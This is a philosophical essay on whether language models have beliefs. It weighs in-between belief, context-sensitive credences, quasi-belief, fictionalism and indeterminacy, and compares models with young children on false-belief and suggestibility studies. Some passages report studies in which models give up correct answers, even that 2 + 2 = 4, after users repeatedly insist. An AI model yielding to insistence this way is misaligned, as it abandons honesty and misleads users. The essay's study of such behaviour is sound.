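In-between belief is a condition in which it is not quite right to say that someone believes a proposition, nor quite right to deny it. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend, she sincerely says that he has no such problem. But when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his denials. In one mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in another she would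 take it back and mean it. According to Schwitzgebel, someone could know everything about how Geraldine tends to speak, feel and reason and still be unable to say whether she believes he smokes while she is working on a client's account and not thinking about him. He thinks this is because there are "no further facts to report" once those tendencies have been described.

Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, rejects Schwitzgebel's theory of belief but grants that in cases like this, whether the subject has the belief seems to have no clear answer. Schwitzgebel points out that an internal state may play only part of a belief's causal role, and that behaviour may only partly fit an interpretation, so representationalists and interpretationists should expect in-between cases too.

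Geraldine's confidence that her son smokes changes with her situation, so she differs from someone who is simply unsure, with a steady credence of about one half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her credence is 0.9 late at night and 0.1 at lunch. The average is 0.5, but she would bet differently from someone whose credence is always 0.5. If each bet were worth taking only at a credence above 0.8, the steady person would refuse to bet either that he smokes or that he doesn't. Geraldine would take the first bet at night and the second at lunch.

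The philosopher H. H. Price made a similar distinction in his lecture *Half-Belief*, held in the Gifford Archives. Someone who is mildly confident that a letter will come tomorrow stays mildly confident all day unless he gets new evidence. A half-belief, by contrast, disappears when the circumstances change, even without new evidence. A man who usually avoids walking under ladders will walk under one without a qualm if he is about to miss a train.

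### Whether credences can do the same work

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, argues that credences can handle cases of in-between belief after all. How strongly someone believes p depends on what else she takes for granted. If D(p, B) is her credence in p given background information B, she can have D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B₁) = 1 without conflict. When her situation changes, a different credence becomes active. In-between belief might then just be a credence that is very sensitive to context.

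Schwitzgebel replied with the example of Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a black student writes an excellent essay than when a white student does. If her credence shifts with the situation, it is unclear what her general attitude is while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. She might also undervalue a black student's essay on equality at the same moment she judges its conclusion true, and a single credence can't be both high and low.

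In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom answers that Juliet's credence may shift only when something triggers it, so it can have a definite value while she mows the lawn. He doubts that anyone could tell two simultaneous attitudes from one that fluctuates rapidly, since people are poor judges of their own credences. He claims only that shifting credences explain some cases of this kind.

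Rowbottom has shown that credences can describe Geraldine, but he needs a different credence for each kind of situation. The resulting list is close to what Schwitzgebel wanted, a description of her tendencies that can't be reduced to a single number. The two still disagree about whether a single credence underlies everything she says and does at a given moment.

That is very hard to test in people but easier in a language model. Researchers can copy a conversation, ask for a probability in one copy and offer a bet in the other. If the two answers imply different credences, Rowbottom could say that the question changed the credence, but a credence that changed with every question would predict nothing. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that credences seem sufficient for the strongest models, while Schwitzgebel's fuller description may be more useful for weaker ones.

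### A model that gives way

Suppose a model reliably says that Madrid is the capital of Spain, plans trips accordingly and corrects a user who says it is Barcelona, but agrees with her after she insists ten times. On Schwitzgebel's account, we should ask whether anything excuses the lapse. For example, a skater who believes the ice is thin might not warn others because he wants them to fall in, and that wish excuses his silence.

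If the model agreed that the capital was Barcelona but still booked a train to Madrid when the user asked for one to the capital, a wish to end the argument could excuse it in the same way. If it booked the train to Barcelona and went back to treating Madrid as the capital only in a new conversation, the lapse would have spread too far to excuse, and "in-between" would be a better description. Dutta and colleagues' DeepSeek model looks more like the skater, since it returned to the right answers within the same conversation. Their small Llama model looks more like an in-between case, since the argument continued to disrupt its answers.

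Rowbottom's later paper describes how a credence can shift either because a person gets new information or because her mood or fears change while her information stays the same. Either kind of shift could happen in a model when a user keeps insisting that the capital of Spain is Barcelona. The model might treat the insistence as evidence about Spain, or the quarrel might make it more agreeable about everything. To find out which, researchers could have a user quarrel with the model about pizza toppings and then suggest, once, that the capital of Spain is Barcelona. If the model accepted this more readily than it would have without the quarrel, agreeableness would be the better explanation.

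Chalmers also suggests treating a model as an in-between believer on questions where its answer depends on the prompt. Where it consistently gives the same wrong answer, he thinks it has a false belief. The in-between description therefore applies to particular propositions, and it is useful only if there aren't too many of them. Schwitzgebel says the usual profiles of belief would have little purpose if most people were like Geraldine on most subjects. Similarly, calling a model in-between about everything would barely help anyone predict its behavior.

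Greater consistency wouldn't be enough for Schwitzgebel, since he considers any system without conscious experiences an in-between case at best.

### Quasi-belief

Chalmers describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On his definition, a system quasi-believes p if, under a suitable method of interpretation, its behaviour counts as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is defining only quasi-belief, and he leaves open whether the system really believes p. Quasi-beliefs can still be used to explain and predict behaviour as beliefs are. If a model quasi-believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain and quasi-desires to help, we can expect it to send a tourist looking for the capital to Madrid.

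Chalmers's "generalised propositional attitudes" are broader. A propositional attitude is a state, such as a belief, desire or supposition, that is directed at a proposition. The generalised kind doesn't have to resemble a sentence in its content, so a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings counts. It doesn't require a mind either, so the states of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 also count. Chalmers still distinguishes representing something from having it as a goal.

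Congdon objects that ELIZA could also be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like one of degree. Chalmers can reply that an interpretation has to help with prediction, and attributing beliefs and desires to ELIZA doesn't help. That reply works for quasi-beliefs, but if even a thermostat has generalised attitudes, having them can't be what makes a language model special.

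Congdon also thinks that we must eventually find out whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. How much remains to be found out depends on one's theory of belief. An interpretationist who accepts Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief as a definition of belief would already count quasi-beliefs as beliefs. A representationalist would still have to investigate, because Block's machine with its database of conversations would have quasi-beliefs about Madrid but no beliefs. For Schwitzgebel, the question of consciousness would remain.

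Whether quasi-beliefs are enough also depends on why someone is asking. An engineer who wants to predict which city an agent will book needs to know only its quasi-beliefs, but these don't settle whether the agent can lie or whether frustrating its desires would harm it. Chalmers expects some of the remaining disputes to be partly verbal, because there are several notions of belief and people may disagree about which deserves the name. There is still a substantive question about which systems meet the requirements of each notion.

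The prefix "quasi-" can also mislead readers into thinking that a model with quasi-beliefs has no beliefs. Chalmers's definition leaves that question open, so the claim that a model has *only* quasi-beliefs needs a separate argument.

### Belief as a useful pretence

Fictionalists about models' beliefs think that attributing beliefs to models is a useful pretence. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends a related view about chatbots' text. Many theories of meaning imply that this text is meaningless, because chatbots have no intention to communicate, follow no conventions or lack the right causal links to the world. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" learns something. Mallory explains this by proposing that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks.

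Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, took it as a sign of delusion when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program. On Mallory's view, she could have known that ELIZA was only a program while imagining that it understood her.

People can learn about real things through make-believe. If someone says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. A user might similarly pretend that a model believes Madrid is the capital to predict which ticket it will buy. But one can accept Mallory's view of chatbots' text without being a fictionalist about their beliefs. Mallory notes that a parrot's brain might represent things even if its speech means nothing, and the same could be true of a model.

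The fiction that Italy is a boot helps people describe where a town is, but it is no help with questions such as which foot the boot fits or who is wearing it. If attributing beliefs to a model had no such limits and always predicted its behaviour correctly, even in unusual situations, Dennett would say that the model really had beliefs. A fictionalist who disagrees has to name something that believers have and the model lacks, such as consciousness or an internal state that plays the role of a belief. That is a reasonable answer, but the argument against belief then depends on the missing feature, and calling the attribution a fiction adds nothing to it.

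We can also look at how people treat a model to judge whether they are only pretending that it has beliefs. Price observed that a theatregoer may cry over the heroine but doesn't ring the police when the villain catches her. Someone who lets an agent spend her money on a ticket to Madrid doesn't hold back in this way, so she doesn't seem to be pretending that the agent has the right city. But she could trust a map just as much without thinking that it believed anything. Her reliance shows that she takes the agent's information seriously, but she may still not seriously think that it has a belief.

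Some philosophers are fictionalists about belief in general, and Schwitzgebel cites Toon as an example. If human beliefs are also useful fictions, a model that fits the fiction as well as a person does has an equal claim to belief. Fictionalism counts against belief in models only if there is some reason to treat models differently from people.

### Deciding what the word should mean

People developed the concept of belief mainly to describe one another, and there may be no settled answer to whether it applies to language models. Schwitzgebel thinks the everyday concept contains conflicting ideas. People sometimes talk as if beliefs were items stored in the head that cause what we do. But they would also say that an alien believed something if it acted and felt the right way, whatever was in its head. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko thinks the ordinary concept does require stored internal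 causes, and that we should revise it if there are none. The two ways of thinking about belief rarely lead to different conclusions about people, so there has been little need to choose between them.

Schwitzgebel argues that we should choose a definition of belief that ignores internal machinery. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, feels and reasons about them exactly as she does, but his inner workings are so different that philosophers say he "schmelieves" it. We would want a word for what the two have in common, and we would use it for new acquaintances whose inner workings we knew nothing about. Schwitzgebel thinks this broader, more useful sense is what "believe" meant, or should have meant, all along. This is a good argument against making belief depend on the details of internal machinery. But Jordan shares Trina's feelings as well as her behaviour,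 so the example doesn't show that we should attribute beliefs to a system that feels nothing.

Schwitzgebel expects loose usage to settle whether machines have beliefs. His term belief*, which leaves out consciousness, would be more careful, but it is awkward to say aloud. He expects people to say that a robot "thinks" the pills are in the drawer, and eventually to take this as literally true. Asking whether the robot *really* believes it will then sound like "a philosopher's quibble".

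Shanahan recommends resisting this drift. He thinks words like "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are, and that we should keep reminding ourselves how the systems work. As a third option, Chalmers suggests that researchers deliberately design new, more precise categories. That might also reduce confusion between disciplines, since Millière and Buckner warn that researchers who use psychological terms differently risk misunderstanding one another.

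Schwitzgebel's prediction about language is plausible, but it doesn't tell us whether models have beliefs in the current sense of the word. If "believe" changes its meaning, "the model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain" could become true without any change in the model. He accepts this, and says that people would need other words for debating whether robots are conscious. The risk is that people will keep drawing conclusions based on the old meaning, for example that a model can suffer when it turns out to be wrong.

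### The same model on each view

Suppose again that a model answers "Madrid", plans trips accordingly, gives way when a user insists that the answer is wrong, and answers "Madrid" again in the next conversation. The table compares each position's account of this case.

| Position | What it says about the model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| In-between belief | The model partly fits the profile of someone who believes that Madrid is the capital. | The lapse affects only what it says under pressure, so it believes this after all, or it rarely uses the fact even when nobody is pressing it. |
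| Context-sensitive credence | Its credence in Madrid is high until the user insists, and then falls. | Copies of the conversation made at the same point give answers and bets that no single credence can explain. |
| Quasi-belief | It quasi-believes that Madrid is the capital, at least until it gives way. Whether it believes this is a separate question. | A description that doesn't mention beliefs predicts its answers and bookings better and is as easy to use. |
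| Fictionalism | It doesn't believe anything about Spain, but pretending that it does helps us to predict it. | It turns out to have the feature that the fictionalist says it lacks. |
| Indeterminacy | The present concept of belief gives no answer, so people have to decide how to extend it. | People who know all the relevant facts about the model agree on an answer, and for the same reasons that guide them when they attribute beliefs to one another. |

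Some of these positions are compatible. A model could be an in-between believer about Madrid and also have a quasi-belief about it, because the term "quasi-belief" leaves open what the state really is. But a fictionalist can't accept that the model is an in-between believer, since that would make the attribution partly true.

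## Young children as a test case

A three-year-old may say at breakfast that she has a dog and at lunch that she doesn't, and a determined adult can probably get her to say that she has a horse. Hardly anyone concludes that she has no beliefs. Denying beliefs to a language model because it is inconsistent therefore looks like a double standard. The argument behind this thought runs as follows:

1. Young children contradict themselves, are easily led and often grasp only part of what they say.
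2. Young children have beliefs all the same.
3. Current language models are no worse than young children in these respects.
4. So these failings don't show that models lack beliefs.

Some people have made similar comparisons with students and animals. The blogger Downes quotes a complaint that models change their answers, forget their commitments and have no stable opinions, and responds by asking how we know that students have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald mention that rabbits, spiders and possibly even fish have beliefs without being super-intelligent.

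Young children make a better test case than students or spiders. A sceptic can say that students are more consistent than models, and spiders can't contradict themselves because they don't speak. Children of three and four talk a lot, and they make some of the same kinds of mistakes as models.

The argument is meant only to remove an objection. The claim that nothing as inconsistent as a language model could have beliefs is false if even one believer is just as inconsistent.

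### "Daddy is a doctor"

Dennett used the example of a child to show that a speaker may understand little of her own sentence. He introduced it in *Content and Consciousness* (1969) and returned to it in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). Someone asks a small girl what her father does, and she says "Daddy is a doctor". Dennett wondered what she would have to know to believe it. Perhaps she should be able to add that he makes sick people better, or perhaps it is enough if she knows that he isn't a baker. She probably has no idea that there are fake doctors, or that a doctor needs a licence. Her understanding of the sentence will grow for years, and Dennett thought that any point at which we called it complete would be arbitrary. He concluded that belief comes in degrees because understanding does, and that the girl "sorta" believes that her father is a doctor.

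This is different from having a low credence. The girl may be completely certain, but what she is certain of has less content. Her case is like Mrs. T's in reverse, since Mrs. T gradually lost the knowledge that had given her sentence about McKinley its meaning.

If belief required complete understanding, adults would also lack many of the beliefs we attribute to them. Plenty of people believe that their pension is invested in bonds but couldn't say what a bond is. So partial understanding doesn't rule out belief, though it can make a belief's content less rich or less definite.

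A current model understands "Daddy is a doctor" much better than the girl does, if understanding is judged by what each can say. It can explain medical licences, name the specialities and describe how to spot a quack. But when the girl falls and hurts her knee, she goes to her father rather than to her uncle the baker, and she can do this before she can explain why. She connects the sentence with a person she can see and with things she does, whereas a model trained on text connects it mainly with other sentences.

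### Understanding that comes bit by bit

Dennett's example concerns one sentence, but Schwitzgebel (1999), in *Gradual Belief Change in Children*, makes a similar point about some of the most important things children learn. Major changes in how a child thinks are unlikely to happen instantly, so children must often be in between understanding something and failing to understand it. Schwitzgebel complains that psychologists studying object permanence and the understanding of false beliefs largely overlooked such states, and that philosophers' theories of belief left too little room for them.

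Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The age at which babies seem to acquire it depends on the test. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about eight months don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth. Slightly older babies do search, but if they have found the toy under one cloth several times and then watch someone hide it under another, they often look under the first cloth again.

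Studies of where babies look suggest an earlier date. In one well-known experiment, four-month-old babies watched a rod move from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. When the block was removed, they looked longer at two separate pieces of rod than at a whole one, as if they had expected the hidden part to be there. But a long look may not express a belief. The post *Phenomenal Expectations and the Developmental Origins of Knowledge of Objects* suggests that the longer look comes from something between knowledge and perceptual experience. A stranger's face can feel familiar to someone who knows they have never met, and a baby might have a similar feeling that something is wrong with the rod.

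Schwitzgebel recommends applying Ryle's account of belief to such cases. On this account, understanding object permanence means being disposed to look for hidden things, look in the right place, be surprised when they aren't there and, later, talk about them sensibly. A ten-month-old has some of these dispositions but not others. This approach lets us describe exactly which ones she has without having to decide whether she "really" believes the toy still exists.

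Understanding false beliefs means recognising that someone else believes something you know to be false. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the classic test for this in 1983. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells the story used in the test. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The child has to say where Maxi will look for it when he comes home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know that the chocolate has moved. None of the three-year-olds in the study answered correctly, compared with 57 per cent of children between four and six and 86 per cent of those between six and nine.

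A figure like 57 per cent could mean that just over half of the children understood perfectly and the rest not at all, or that many of them understood partly. To find out which, researchers have to test the same children repeatedly. Science News' *Learning curve not so smooth* describes a study that tested 52 children this way. In one task, a child had to say where a friend would look for an object. In another, the child found something unexpected in a container, such as a sock in a crayon box, and had to say what she had thought was inside and what another person would think. Nine children passed their first three trials, and eight of them went on passing at a high rate. Of the other 43, only five showed a sudden insight after which they passed consistently, so for most children there was no single day on which they clearly came to understand.

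Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) found differences of degree even in adults. They asked 63 three-year-olds, 60 five-year-olds and 60 adults where a person with a false belief would look for an object. The layout was continuous, so an answer could be a few centimetres off rather than simply right or wrong. At every age, answers were biased towards the place where the participants knew the object was. Children with a larger bias also tended to do worse on the standard false-belief test, even after the researchers allowed for age.

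Many psychologists prefer to explain mixed results by distinguishing competence from performance. *Competence and performance revised* explains that competence is what a child knows and performance is her ability to show it, so a badly designed experiment can hide what she knows. A three-year-old might understand that Maxi is mistaken about where the chocolate is, but fail to hold back the answer uppermost in her mind, the chocolate's real location. Westra objects that this can't be the whole explanation, because children's social experience and language also affect when they pass. *Competence and performance revised* adds that what looks like an obstacle to showing an ability may sometimes be part of how the ability develops.

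Researchers face the same choice when a model answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. They can say that the model has the belief but failed to show it in the second wording, or that it never had the belief and answered correctly only because of the first wording. Schwitzgebel's approach to children offers a third description, on which the model is in between believing and not believing, and no hidden belief lies behind its mixed answers. A child usually grows out of this state, while a model with fixed weights stays in it, but that difference doesn't seem to affect what either of them believes now.

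### Suggestible children and stubborn ones

Courts worry about children's suggestibility because a child may be the only witness to a crime. In a classic 1995 study, the psychologists Michelle Leichtman and Stephen Ceci arranged for a man called Sam Stone to visit children aged three to six at their nursery schools. He stayed for about two minutes and did nothing remarkable. Some of the children had heard stories beforehand about how clumsy he was. Over the following ten weeks, interviewers repeatedly asked these children questions that assumed he had torn a book and dirtied a teddy bear. Then a new interviewer asked them what had happened.

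When the interviewer asked about the book and the bear, 72 per cent of the three- and four-year-olds who had heard both the stories and the leading questions said that Sam had damaged at least one of them. But only 44 per cent said they had seen him do it, and 21 per cent still said so when the interviewer gently questioned it. Among children of the same age who had heard neither the stories nor the leading questions, 10 per cent said he had done any damage.

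The fall from 72 to 21 per cent suggests that the children who said yes were not all in the same state. Some had apparently come to believe they had watched Sam tear the book. Others may have relied on adults' repeated hints that he tore it, which gave a three-year-old fairly good reason to believe it. Others may only have been agreeing with an adult. Dutta and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they pressed models to accept false answers, and dealt with it in much the same way, by asking again after the pressure had stopped.

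The study supports the claim that young children are easily led, but the children were wrong only about a stranger's short visit several weeks earlier. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the same interviewers could have persuaded them that they had no mother, or that dropped cups float. By contrast, some of the models that Sokol and colleagues tested changed their answers on facts as basic as 2 + 2 = 4.

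Katherine Kimura and Alison Gopnik reported in 2019 that young children also revise their beliefs in light of new evidence. Some philosophers reply that this isn't true rationality, which they think requires the ability to reflect on one's reasons. They link this ability to language and to an "age of reason" at about six. In *Reflective belief revision before the age of reason* (2026), Blakey, Dow and colleagues tested whether the ability begins earlier.

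The researchers showed 93 children aged three to six two places where a reward might be. Before each choice, the child watched two informants each indicate a place. One informant was always right, and the other was right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Whenever the unreliable informant misled a child, the child learned that the reward wasn't where she had thought, which corrected one belief. The researchers wanted to know whether she would also learn the more general lesson that this informant's word was a poor reason to believe anything.

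Older children and those with better language were more likely to follow the reliable informant, which suggests they may have learned to do so. But neither age nor language predicted which informant children preferred when they had to choose between the two in a new setting. Blakey and colleagues cautiously conclude that some basic ability to reflect on reasons may appear before the age of six and depend less on language than some philosophers have assumed.

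In other experiments, children hold on to a belief for too long. Stöttinger, Priewasser and Rafetseder (2026), in *Children require more evidence to revise beliefs under gradual perceptual change*, showed children a picture that slowly changed from one thing into another, such as a rabbit into a duck. An earlier study had found that children aged four to eight noticed the second object significantly later than adults did. The new experiments looked for the reason:

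- In the first, 58 children aged three to six had trouble only when the picture changed gradually. When they saw the same images one at a time, outside the sequence, they sorted them much as adults do. They could recognise the duck, so something about the sequence kept them saying "rabbit".
- In the second, with 86 children aged six to eleven, only those of nine and over performed much like adults. Attending to the whole picture and not its details also helped.
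- In the third, the researchers told 47 children aged five and six which two things the picture might show. They did better, but not as well as the children who had seen the images one at a time.

Stöttinger and colleagues suspect that older children may look at the pictures inefficiently, while younger ones may have difficulty with mental imagery. Stubbornness also has other causes. According to *Do reflection prompts promote children's conflict monitoring and revision* (2024), learners often fail to notice that evidence contradicts what they think. When they do notice, they may ignore, reject or reinterpret the evidence to keep their belief.

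So children are easily led, but they also sometimes resist good evidence. The children in Leichtman and Ceci's study accepted a story for which they had no good first-hand evidence, and those in Stöttinger and colleagues' study went on seeing a rabbit when the evidence favoured a duck. A believer ought to yield to evidence and not to insistence, and young children fall short on both counts. If they have beliefs, belief can require only a rough tendency to change one's mind for the right reasons. A model that usually resists insistence and usually accepts good evidence might meet that standard too, although it sometimes makes the same mistakes as the children.

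### Davidson on the concept of belief

Few people would deny that young children have beliefs, but Davidson's work provides an argument that they don't. He required believers to be largely rational, and in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) he also argued that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief.

Part of Davidson's argument concerns surprise. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds no coin. Davidson held that to be surprised, in his sense of the word, the man must notice a contrast between his earlier belief and his present one. That requires a belief about a belief, and therefore the concept of belief. Davidson thought a believer must understand the difference between getting things right and getting them wrong, and that this understanding comes only with language.

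The false-belief task seems to test for the concept that Davidson had in mind. None of Wimmer and Perner's three-year-olds passed it. *In defense of a developmental dogma* (Rakoczy, 2015) defends the traditional view that children begin to use the concept of belief at about four. If Davidson and Rakoczy are both right, a two-year-old who goes to the tin for a biscuit doesn't believe there are biscuits in it. Rakoczy also describes critics who think children acquire a proper understanding of belief much later than four. Their view and Davidson's together imply that many schoolchildren have no beliefs.

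One reply is that children have the concept earlier than the test suggests. Kouwenhoven and colleagues mention psychologists who argue that toddlers, and even infants under two, can pass a false-belief test that doesn't rely on complex language. Most of this evidence comes from measuring where infants look and for how long. It has weakened because other researchers have failed to replicate several of the best-known experiments. Some psychologists also think that only tests using language can show that someone understands false beliefs.

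A better reply is that believing something doesn't require the concept of belief. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up the wrong tree. We would naturally say the dog believes the cat is in that tree. If it then sees the cat in the next tree and runs over, it has corrected a mistake. To do this, it has to register where the cat is, but it doesn't seem to need the thought that it used to believe something else. Similarly, a two-year-old who finds the biscuit tin empty and tries the cupboard has responded to her error, whether or not she can think about errors.

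Davidson could say that the dog and the child are merely startled, and that real surprise involves thinking about one's own beliefs. But if surprise includes that by definition, it is no longer obvious that every believer must be capable of surprise. He also objected that nothing settles exactly what the dog believes, since it has no idea what makes something a tree. Dennett's example suggests an answer. The girl doesn't know exactly what makes someone a doctor, but we still think she has a belief about her father's job, though a less definite one than an adult's.

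Davidson's requirement would be an odd one for sceptics about models to rely on, because many models do better than three-year-olds on the tests. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reports results on stories in which a character's beliefs depend on what he could see. Three open models with 3 billion parameters couldn't solve these reliably, three with 7 billion could, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* (2022) describes a theory that could explain how a system learns this from text. On this theory, children's ability to represent other people's beliefs comes partly from language, including verbs such as "know" and "believe" and sentences like "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies".

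Passing the test may not show that a model has the concept, however. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 open models 192 versions of 12 stories. In half the versions, the main character saw someone move the object and so had a true belief about where it was. Some versions ended with a phrase like "John thinks the wine is in the", and others with "John goes to get the wine from the". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places.

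The word "thinks" made the models better at stories about false beliefs and worse at stories about true ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that people tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they aren't sure whether Bo went, or know that he didn't. If they knew he had gone, they would usually say "Alex knows". The models seem to have learned to associate "thinks" with a mistaken belief, and applied this even when the character had seen everything. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. Young children, by contrast, find false beliefs harder.

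Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't infer that the models lack a real understanding of belief, since a learned association could interfere with that understanding. Adults also found the stories about true beliefs slightly harder than those about false beliefs. But the results show that a high score on stories about false beliefs alone can make a model seem to understand belief better than it does.

A sceptic can still side with Davidson and deny that young children have beliefs. But it is hard to accept that two-year-olds and dogs believe nothing. This is also a different objection from the original one, which was that models are too incoherent and unstable to believe anything. Davidson excludes two-year-olds because they lack the concept of belief.

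### Talking first and acting later

No single score could settle whether models are no worse than children. Leichtman and Ceci questioned children about a visitor, and Sokol and colleagues argued with models about the Moon landing, so their percentages can't be compared. The strongest models are clearly more accurate and consistent than any three-year-old on most subjects that can be put into words. But models and children differ more in what surrounds their mistakes than in accuracy or consistency.

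A child acts on what she believes before she can say it. A toddler who has never said the word "cupboard" may drag a chair over and climb onto it to reach for the shelf where her father put the biscuits. She sees things for herself, and she wants the biscuits whether or not anyone has asked her about them. She will be the same individual tomorrow and will probably remember where they were. If she then tells her grandmother that there aren't any biscuits, we have good reason to suspect that she is fibbing or confused, because we know she climbed onto the chair to get them.

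Language models developed in the opposite order from children. They could discuss cupboards fluently before anyone connected them to a camera, a browser or a robot's arm. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a mistake that may result from this. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief stories so that the character would no longer be mistaken, for example by making a bag transparent so she could see inside. Models often failed on the altered stories. Later researchers found that many of these errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, not from an inability to represent beliefs. Unlike a model trained only on text, a four-year-old has looked through a transparent bag, although she might struggle to explain what "transparent" means.

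Most of the evidence about a chatbot's beliefs is also verbal. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out that if someone keeps investing in the stock market, we can tell she expects it to rise even if she never says so. A chatbot only produces text, so there is much less to check its words against. How much this and the other differences matter depends on the theory of belief.

An interpretationist can use the child's own desires to work out her beliefs. Her hunger explains what she does with the chair, and the two together show what she believes about the shelf. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that an AI agent's goals come from the user's instructions, so the desires we attribute to it only repeat what someone told it to do. But a waiter who takes soup to table nine because the cook told him to still shows that he knows where table nine is. If attributing a goal to an agent helps predict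 what it will do next, an interpretationist has little reason to care where the goal came from.

On Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, feelings also count towards having a belief. The toddler is delighted to find the biscuits and cries if they are gone. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) lists the lack of such feelings among the main differences between models' belief-like states and human beliefs. It adds that human beliefs also vary in how much feeling they involve. People feel strongly about religious and political convictions that they hold for years, but they form and discard beliefs about the weather, or where they left their glasses, with hardly any feeling. So the lack of feeling distinguishes a model more from a child who believes that her mother is coming back than from an adult who believes that it is raining.

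Representationalists care about internal states, and the evidence about children's internal states is indirect. We assume that a three-year-old's brain stores and uses beliefs much as an adult's does, because she is human and will become an adult. Researchers can edit a model's internal states and watch what it does next, which nobody can do with a child. For this reason, Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question about models to be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists.

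Some representationalists set conditions for belief that only humans are likely to meet. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's account, in which people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when evidence goes against them, and hold them more strongly over time. Children may well fit this description, and models probably don't. Whether that excludes models depends on whether we are trying to describe human belief or belief in general. An account of sight in vertebrates would include a type of light-sensitive cell that insects don't generally use for seeing, but insects can still see. An account of human belief might likewise include features that belief in general doesn't need.

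On every theory of belief, it matters that the child remains one individual. If she says that she has a dog and later says that she doesn't, the same person has said both. If each conversation with a model is a separate believer, opposite answers in two conversations don't make any believer inconsistent, but no believer keeps the belief from one day to the next, as the child does.

### Why the same mistake can count for more in a model

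A sceptic can accept that inconsistent children have beliefs and still treat inconsistency as evidence against belief in models. Children show so many other signs of belief that a few contradictions hardly matter, whereas text is most of the evidence we have for belief in a chatbot, so contradictions in it remove a larger share of that evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a certain pattern of contradictions is five times as likely in something without beliefs as in something with them. Someone who has watched a child fetch biscuits and look for her shoes might put the odds that she has beliefs at 99 to 1. After noticing the contradictions, this observer should divide the odds by five, which leaves them at about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95 per cent. Someone who began with even odds that a chatbot has beliefs should end up at 1 to 5, or about 17 per cent. Both observers give the contradictions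 the same weight, so reaching different conclusions about the child and the chatbot is not a double standard.

This reply is fair, but a sceptic who makes it concedes the main point of the argument from children. If contradictions are only evidence against having beliefs, then something can contradict itself and still have beliefs, and other evidence can outweigh the contradictions. The sceptic therefore has to consider all the evidence about a model, not only its inconsistencies.

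The comparison with children also does not show that models have beliefs. Suppose a toy played back a three-year-old's recorded sentences in random order. It would play both "I have a dog" and "I don't have a dog", and it would play "My daddy is a doctor" without any understanding of what a doctor is. The toy would be about as incoherent as the child, but it would have no beliefs. Unlike the toy, the child has a life in which her sentences are connected with what she sees, wants and does.

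An agent that uses tools has more of those connections than a chatbot. The post *Scattered thoughts on what it means for an LLM to believe* recounts a discussion among three people about whether a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. One thought that a model that only completes a sentence about the tower's location correctly has no belief, because it can't act on the information. Another thought that completing the sentence was enough for some kind of belief. But all three agreed that an agent has the belief if it books travel and a hotel in Paris when someone asks for a trip to the Eiffel Tower.
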